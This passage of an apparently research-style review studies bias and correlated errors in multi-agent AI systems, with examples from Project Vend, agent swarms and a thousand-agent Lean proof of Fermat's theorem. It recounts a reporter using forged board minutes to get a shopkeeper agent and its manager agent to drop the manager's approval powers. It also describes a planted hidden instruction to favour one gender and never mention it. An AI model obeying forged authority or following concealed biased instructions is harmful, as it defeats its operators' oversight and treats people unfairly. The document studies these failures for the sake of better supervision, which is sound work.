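Researchers first studied this kind of favouritism in models that grade answers. Su and colleagues take the term "self-enhancement bias" from a 2023 study of language models as judges by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. The problem persists in newer models. All four judges in the 2026 experiment on customer complaints showed it, and Mao and colleagues cite work from the same year by Choi, Zhu and Li in which the speaker's identity skewed which answer won a debate between models.

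Tests for bias in judging and delegating need similar controls. A judge that rates its own answers highly is biased only if they are no better than the others, so researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as a known correct answer. Hiding model names may reduce bias less in judging than in delegating, because a judge reads the whole text and might recognise its own style, while a coordinator choosing a worker for the first time sees only a name and a description.

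Gao and colleagues needed written profiles of eleven models and had two judges from outside that group, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, write them. This removes the direct conflict of interest but doesn't make the judges accurate. Their assessments had a rank correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean that both judges ranked the models in the same order.

### When choosing among workers pays

Bias in choosing workers matters only if the choice makes a difference. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, argue that choosing pays only if the agents differ in performance or cost. They measure the possible benefit as

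appropriateness = accuracy with the best choice every time / accuracy with a random choice.

If all agents are equally good at everything, the ratio is 1 and a coordinator may as well pick at random. The theorem about larger differences constructs one problem on which those differences help, so it shows only that such problems exist.

Suppose half the questions are about law and half about mathematics. Agent A is right 90% of the time in law and 50% in mathematics, and agent B is the reverse. Choosing the better agent for each subject gives 90% accuracy and choosing at random gives 70%, so the ratio is 1.29. Suppose instead A is right 90% of the time in both subjects and B 50%. The ratio is again 1.29, but the user can get the full 90% by always using A. In that case a coordinator is worth having only if B is much cheaper and good enough for some of the questions.

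This suggests comparing the best choice with the best single agent as well as with a random one. Compared with the best single agent, the first example still gives 90 / 70 = 1.29, while the second gives 1. The Conductor's workers resemble the first example. GPT-5 was best at competition mathematics and Gemini 2.5 Pro at graduate-level science, and the Conductor got its best coding results by having Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the program. ToolOrchestra's savings depend more on price differences.

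Bhatt and colleagues also tested people as coordinators. Eighty participants could answer mathematics questions themselves or give up points to pass them to another person or to Llama 3 70B. An earlier group without help had averaged 60%. With the option to delegate, people averaged 58%, and with suggestions about when to do so, 61%. These differences are small, but little improvement was possible because the model was more accurate than the average person only on college mathematics, 51% to 44%. Always choosing the better of the two would have raised the average from 59.7% to 62.0%.

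Differences between workers aren't enough if the task doesn't divide well. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a task as a network of dependent steps and look for single links whose removal would split it into independent parts. Workers tend to help where such links are sparse, while one agent often handles tightly connected work better. Current models don't reliably make this distinction. In *MS-Eval* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol delegated the most aggressively and gained nothing from it. Only Kimi K3, which delegated conservatively, did better with workers than alone on performance, efficiency and cost together.

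### Whether training removes the bias

Orchestrator-8B spread its calls almost evenly over GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-32B, which Su and colleagues present as a sign that training had removed strong biases. But an even spread doesn't show that the coordinator is unbiased, because an impartial coordinator should use a worker more if it is better than the rest. Training also raised the share of calls to the coordinator's own family from 23% to 33%, probably because Qwen3-32B is cheap and the reward favours cheap workers, not because the coordinator prefers its own family. The share of calls can't distinguish between these explanations, either before or after training.

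The Conductor supports the idea that a coordinator takes on its designer's priorities. Its reward did not account for cost, and it came to use mainly the three most powerful models. It rarely used the open models until Nielsen and colleagues trained it without the others. It cost more per question than two of the four rival methods they tested, although it was far more accurate than either.

Uno-Orchestra comes closest to testing whether training removes a preference for names. Cui and colleagues trained a 7B coordinator that saw its workers only as "Worker 1", "Worker 2" and so on, and they reassigned these labels for every task. When they revealed the workers' names, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question increased from $0.16 to $0.82. The coordinator spent more on familiar names even though its reward included cost.

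That penalty was weak, however. With b = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c for the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and S for a small bonus of at most 0.10 for a well-formed plan, the reward was

R = b × (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − c)) + (1 − b) × S.

A right answer was worth 1.0 at the lowest cost and 0.9 at the highest, so the coordinator lost little by paying for a well-known model. A heavier cost penalty might have removed this preference. The experiment also couldn't detect self-preference in the narrow sense, because the coordinator was a Qwen model and none of its nine main workers were.

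*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also hid the workers' names. Its coordinator chose between a cheap, weak worker and an expensive, strong one, using a description of each. During training, the cheap worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics benchmark and fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The coordinator seems to have chosen based on the task. When the researchers removed cost from the reward, the workers used 24% to 82% more tokens (weighted by price), so the designer's priorities again had a large effect. Because the names were hidden, the coordinator couldn't favour a model family, so the experiment can't show whether training would have removed such a bias.

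The designer's choices can also affect training in ways less visible than the reward weights. In ToolOrchestra, the coordinator learns about its workers from descriptions that another model wrote after ten tasks, and a mistaken description could steer work away from a good worker. GPT-5 is one of the workers, and it also judges whether answers are correct during training. This dual role poses little risk when the answer is a name or a date that GPT-5 compares with a known solution. The risk would be much greater for a market report, because GPT-5 would be grading prose it might have written.

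## Project Vend: an AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

A supervisor may make the same mistakes as its worker even if it doesn't favor models from its own family. Anthropic found this kind of bias, correlated errors, in Project Vend, an experiment with the start-up Andon Labs in which one Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and a second acted as its chief executive.

### The shop and its chief executive

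In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop. It found stock, set prices and dealt over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic staff. It lost money, giving discounts indiscriminately, handing out too many free items and letting staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. The company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a manager named Seymour Cash, partly to push it to perform and partly to stop the giveaways. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. When Claudius wanted to treat a customer leniently, Cash could approve or refuse. In one message, Cash announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin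 below 50%. Both agents ran on the same model.

Cash had a narrower job than most coordinators. It set goals and decided on requests, but it didn't split a task into briefs or combine the results. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how well a coordinator judges its workers' decisions.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it.

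These are counts without starting values, so they don't show whether the shop gave away less overall. Suppose it had granted 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, or $300 in total. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, the total would be $340. The shop also opened new locations during this phase, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales. A high approval rate doesn't prove bad judgement either, since some of the requests may have been reasonable, and Anthropic did not report how many were.

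Profits did improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The best-selling custom product, a stress ball, had a margin of over 40%, while shop-branded hats lost about 50% each.

Anthropic gives little of the credit to Cash, concluding that pressure from the manager "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance. One of the changes that helped most was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. This made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. Better tools also helped. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost, and payment links let Claudius collect the money before ordering. A third agent, Clothius, took over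 custom merchandise, and Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate.

That division of credit is a judgement by people who watched the shop closely, not a measurement. The model, prompts, tools and management all changed within a few months, and staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. There was no second shop without a manager to compare it with.

In some incidents the two agents did fail together. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius didn't object, and Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. On some nights the agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence", congratulating each other more and more effusively, until Anthropic stopped it with firmer prompts. A manager with different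 habits might have ended the conversation. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots and attributes this to the shared model.

### The forged board papers

Anthropic also let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions of the shop in a three-week trial. In an article republished by To Vima, the Journal's Joanna Stern reports that the first version, which ran on the older Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager, held out until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. They persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5, which it gave away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

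The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash in charge. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a document supposedly proving that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff. She added forged board minutes that suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius relayed this to Cash, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

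Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions because its context had filled up with messages. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Neither explanation accounts for how the forgery reached Cash. Long only had to deceive Claudius, which then presented her case to Cash. Cash heard that it had lost its authority from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise, and then discussed the news with Claudius.

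The trial shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen or whether a different manager would have prevented it, because the newsroom tried only one manager and changed the model at the same time. The customers were also trying hard to break the shop. A controlled test would run the same shopkeeper with no manager, with a manager running on the same model, and with a manager running on another company's model, and send all three shops the same customers. Andon Labs has kept the hierarchy. Fortune (2026) reports that its newer businesses, which include a shop and a café, each have a lead agent as chief executive over subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

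### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a worker and its supervisor each judge a decision wrongly with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. A bad decision goes through when both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both make an error if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, the correlation r multiplied by the variance p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by p gives p + r(1 − p), the share of the worker's errors that the supervisor misses. With p at 10%, the results are as follows.

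| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Worker's errors that the supervisor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

An independent supervisor would catch nine errors in ten. At a correlation of 0.6 it catches fewer than four.

Better models make fewer joint errors, but correlation then has a larger relative effect. If both agents err only 1% of the time and the correlation is still 0.6, both are wrong on 0.604% of decisions. That is 60 times the rate for independent errors, compared with 6.4 times when p was 10%. As p approaches zero, the share of the worker's errors that the supervisor misses falls toward r, so at a correlation of 0.6 the supervisor misses at least 60% of them, however good the two models become.

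### How similar are the errors of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets. Two contained multiple-choice answers, from 349 models on 12,032 questions (the HuggingFace leaderboard) and from 71 models on 14,042 questions (the Helm leaderboard). In the third, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, against 12.7% for random choice.

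These percentages are more useful for showing which models resemble each other than as values of r in the formula, where they can't be used because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than others of similar accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect. By the same regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

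Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement of any connection between them. When they used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A supervisor with this fault would accept mistakes it shared with a worker and reject some of the worker's better ideas.

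Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, is therefore

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where chance means two independent models of the same accuracy. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. On yes-or-no questions with definite answers, two independent models that are right 90% of the time agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. In this simple case, with equal accuracy, CAPA is identical to the r in the formula above.

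They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation reflects real differences in quality, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

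Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in higher bands were more similar to each other. The data are multiple-choice answers from openly available models. The experiment doesn't explain why similarity rose with ability, though harder questions seemed to account for little of the increase.

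### Measurements on newer models

The same pattern appears in models from 2026. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). When one model was wrong, a second model was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate.

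Among these strong models, the correlation did not clearly depend on whether they came from the same company. It averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, it was 0.42 across companies and 0.32 among the Gemini models. Google was the only company with several strong models in the test, so the result might be different for models that are all Claude or all GPT.

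Some of this correlation comes from questions that are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the other strong models, the correlation fell to 0.28 on the first set and 0.19 on the second. But if a shopkeeper and its manager both approve a bad contract, the reason matters little. Errors in the answer key are a more serious concern. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong on those questions, which would account for a quarter of the errors of a model with an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting the key barely changed the correlation among weaker models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that this result is weak evidence about strong ones.

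Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. On all three datasets the best single model matched or beat the majority of the nine. By the same formula, a worker and a supervisor whose errors correlate at 0.56 amount to 1.3 independent opinions.

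Results on other tasks differ on whether family matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models estimate quantities, found that the errors of related models were no more alike than those of unrelated ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those errors are distances from the outcome, not right-or-wrong judgements, so these figures don't belong in the formula either.

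The most encouraging result comes from work closer to a supervisor's job. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors made by either model, and each model errs 10% of the time, a 20% overlap implies a correlation of about 0.26. This is well below 0.56, perhaps because the models differed in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in programming tasks as requirements.

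### Choosing a supervisor from another company

Correlated answers are only indirect evidence about supervision, since checking a decision differs from making it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested checking directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They defined a checker's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a worker is right 70% of the time and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking others in their family, and most from checking other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

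Part of that ranking may come from the choice of workers. A strong model checking itself has few errors left to find, while the other families include weaker models with much more room for improvement. *Verification Mirage* (2026) deals with this better. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was their own, after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were. A model that accepts 30% of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept 50% to 79% of its own. This is good evidence against using the same model in both roles, as Anthropic did with Cash and Claudius.

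An outside model is not always a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude did best on the code, while the outside models did better on the tutorials. The experiment is small, and it counted the errors found with an automatic matcher that nobody checked by hand.

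A weaker supervisor can be more independent and still be a poor choice. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors of strong models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. When the two agents have different error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

With a strong worker that errs 8% of the time and an open supervisor that errs 34% of the time, roughly the rates in that experiment, 3.6% of decisions are wrong and get past the supervisor. A second strong model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the worker's, would let 4.8% through. The open supervisor is slightly safer on this measure, but it would also object to a third of the worker's good decisions, compared with 3.5% for the strong one. In a shop, such a manager would regularly block ordinary sales, or people would learn to overrule it.

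A strong model from another company is therefore a sensible default supervisor, mainly because it avoids a model's leniency towards its own errors, but it is far from an independent check. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful. Other companies do the same, so a rival's model might have been just as generous with refunds.

Cash knew of the board vote only through Claudius, so a manager running on any company's model would have started from the same false report. A direct line to Andon Labs would have let the manager check that report. A fixed rule that only Andon Labs could change the manager's powers would have made the forged minutes useless, whichever model was in charge.

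## One lead among identical agents: game-building swarms and the Fermat proof

Seymour Cash and Claudius, the manager and shopkeeper of Project Vend, ran on the same model. In 2026 Anthropic tried this arrangement on a much larger scale, putting one agent in charge of up to 79 copies of itself to build a game, and later one in charge of 999 to prove a theorem. The games were bad, but the proof was correct. The bias at issue is a broad form of correlated error. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, good or bad, so a lead chosen from among them may share its workers' mistakes.

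### A chief executive for a game studio

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five models and three prompts. The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

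The prompts made little difference. With all three, the games didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were inscrutable and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which a chief executive agent running on the same model would share.

This is weak evidence against hierarchy, though. When every game is bad, a better-organised swarm has little chance to stand out. Anthropic also averaged its two measures of coordination over the three prompts, so the published figures don't show whether a chief executive changed how the agents worked.

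One measure is the fraction of pull requests merged by the end. A pull request is a proposal to add an agent's changes to the main version of the program. If two agents change the same lines differently, their requests conflict, and work is lost unless one of the agents reconciles the two versions.

The other measure, code sharing, shows how far agents work in each other's files. If an agent wrote a share p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p, which is its score for that file. Its overall score is the average over all files, weighted by p:

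code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A simple average would give 0.5, so the weighting stops one small edit from making a solitary agent look collaborative. An agent that wrote 5% of each of ten files scores 0.95. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

The two measures need to be read together, because agents that never touch each other's files can merge everything without cooperating. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did roughly this. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files, but in swarms of 80 they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, merged few of them and abandoned many that conflicted. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its pull requests while sharing a relatively large amount of code.

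Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper tier than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, so the ability to work with others did not simply follow general capability. A developer who picked a coordinator by general ranking would have passed over Sonnet 5. But the measures are of whole swarms, and a model whose copies cooperate well as peers may still be a mediocre lead.

### The same choice, many times over

In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at once, and 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, with a separate project for each agent, over half the agents chose either ray tracers, which render images, or compilers that can compile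 themselves. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, though they could have warned each other.

Such habits can bring down a shared system. In one case, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

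A lead can easily fix part of this problem. Suppose ten agents choose among ten equally useful tasks. If they choose at random, they cover 6.5 of the tasks on average. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the same favourite, as with the branch name, and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, they cover only 4.3. A lead that gives each agent a different task covers all ten. The lead doesn't have to be more capable than the other agents to do this, and a numbered list of tasks would work equally well.

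A lead helps much less when the design most agents favour is a mistake. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 60% chance of choosing the same flawed design. Without a lead, about 18 adopt it and 12 try something else. A lead running on the same model also has a 60% chance of choosing it, and if it does, all 30 build it. On average 18 agents work on the flawed design either way, but with a lead, either all 30 do or none do. When all 30 do, no agent is left trying another design whose results might have exposed the flaw.

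This assumes that the lead has no information that the others lack. A lead that has read everyone's findings has a different context and might choose better, if the important findings reach it. In a test from the same August report, groups often overlooked facts that only one member had.

### One lead and 999 helpers

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it.

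Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of the Fermat proof in September 2026. Its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and they also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others. Any agent could look up what was ready to prove, so the record replaced part of a manager's work.

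In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then tried to reproduce the result without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They told one agent to divide the problem and assign the parts. They told the other 999 to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. Beyond that, the agents decided how to organise the work.

| | First formalisation | Thousand-agent run |
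|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | The theorem's statement, the Lean library Mathlib and two earlier projects | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database |
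| Direction | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones towards it, so Anthropic had already done the first and perhaps hardest part of dividing the problem. The 47 lemmas came from the first formalisation.

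According to a Russian news report on the run, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead created five database tables in the first ten minutes, for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then divided the helpers evenly, with 16 or 17 on each statement.

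After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead postponed 47 statements that helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took them without waiting for the lead.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

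The lead first assigned nearly four-fifths of the helpers to statements that it postponed within half an hour. This mistake did little harm, because the lead saw in the shared record where the team was making progress and changed its plan.

### What a proof checker rejects

A market report written from a slanted brief can look sound to the customer. In the Fermat run, Lean checked every proof against a statement that the lead could not alter, regardless of which agent had written the proof or who had assigned the work. If the lead gave helpers a wrong approach, they failed to produce a valid proof, which wasted time but could not make the final result false.

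The earlier voting example shows how much this changes. There, a coordinator that misframed 10% of questions produced at least 10% wrong answers. Suppose instead that a lead chooses an unworkable plan 10% of the time, the checker rejects the result and the team tries again. The average number of attempts is

1 / (1 − 0.10) = 1.11.

The team does 11% more work and accepts no wrong answers. The 11% figure holds only if each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Identical agents may keep returning to the same unworkable plan, in which case the team runs out of time.

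The checker is also a far more independent judge than Cash was of Claudius. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a language model is statistical, while Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, applies fixed logical rules. The kernel can still have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, present in stable versions up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. The usual safeguard is to run independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two external checkers confirmed Anthropic's first formalisation.

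A more common danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the intended mathematics. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports the same problem on a public website, where agents produced valid proofs of incorrectly formulated questions. Lean can't detect this mathematical form of slanted framing. Anthropic avoided it for the main theorem by confirming that the statement matched Mathlib's.

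In Prove2Me, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. The same check would suit a coordinator's briefs. For the cargo-bike report, a worker could restate the question using only its brief, and the retailer could compare that with the original request. If the worker wrote "how fast will demand grow?", the retailer would easily see the slant before any research began.

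A checker also doesn't detect waste. Lean accepted both formalisations, although one was seven times as long as the other. Failed early attempts made up about 7% of the first one's lines, excluding boilerplate. A lead could assign the same lemma to 20 helpers, and all their proofs would pass.

Neglected routes are even harder to detect, because they leave nothing to check. If the lead had believed the 1% estimate and abandoned Langlands–Tunnell, Lean would have had no false proof to reject, but the theorem would have remained unproved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives reason to distrust such estimates. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. Another estimate was too low. One agent expected a lemma to take days, until another noticed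 that, as stated, it needed a result the project had expected to take months.

That second agent ran on the same model, so copies can correct each other when one looks at a problem afresh. The agents also usually checked that a statement was true before any of them worked on it, which caught several false ones early. But the copies' estimates won't necessarily differ, so a lead that polls its helpers may only get the same guess it would have made itself.

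The game had no comparable checker. The swarms could measure whether their code fitted together but not whether anyone would want to play the game. Models newer than those in the game experiment can build much more. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows and an installer. But that task was also easier to check than the game, since a program can test whether a system starts or a file saves correctly. A market report is more like the game, since software can verify its sums but not its choice of what to investigate.

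### Shared records in place of a manager

Some teams have no lead. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to the shared repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose again. The agents used tests to find what still failed. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

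This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files and gave the new compiler only a random selection, so that different agents found different bugs. The agents had relied on files and tests instead of a manager's assignments, but a person had to find the new way of dividing the work. A lead running on the same model might have found one too, or might have been stuck on the same bug.

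Anthropic's August report describes another team without a lead. It gave 45 agents a forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects. A separate agent judged the results. With Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's discoveries lay outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

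Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The fixed assignment kept the independent agents out of places where the swarm found more than a hundred flaws. The swarm, which was free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, missed nine that the independent agents caught. A lead that assigns every worker a territory therefore risks excluding places that contain flaws, though letting the team choose for itself risks missing flaws that seem harder to find.

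A shared record can become a bottleneck, just as a coordinator can. Chen and colleagues explain that in earlier Lean projects, changing one file meant recompiling everything that depended on it, so large swarms had to wait in a single queue to merge their work. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs separately, so agents can build on a statement while others are still proving it.

How much the lead contributed to the thousand-agent proof is unknown, because neither the setup that Martin and colleagues describe nor the Russian account of the results includes a run without a lead. The first formalisation can't serve as that comparison, because it differed in model, number of agents and starting material. Much of the speed may have come from the number of agents alone. Eleven days is 264 hours, so unless the first team had more than 108 agents, the second used more agent-hours.

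A fair test would give three teams the same model, materials, database and checker. One team would have a lead, one would have a simple program that hands out unfinished statements at random, and one would have neither. If the program did as well as the lead, the lead's value would lie in keeping agents from working on the same thing. If the lead did better, the difference would come from its judgement, perhaps in postponing 47 statements or in sending 750 helpers to the one that an agent had almost given up on. The team with neither might struggle most in the first ten minutes, because a thousand identical agents could all try to create the same five tables.

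## Planted-bias experiments: how one agent's slant moves through a system

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem ran on one model, so if the lead made a bad choice, any of its helpers could equally have made it. To separate one agent's influence from the tendencies all the agents share, researchers can give one agent a known slant, run the same system with and without that slant, and count how many results change. Most of this work concerns social stereotypes, and one experiment plants fixed opinions about public policy.

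### A hidden instruction to favour female students

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a gender bias in systems that predict which students will fail a school course. The prompts of chosen agents included a hidden instruction to treat female students much more favourably in borderline cases and never to mention doing so. A second version favoured male students.

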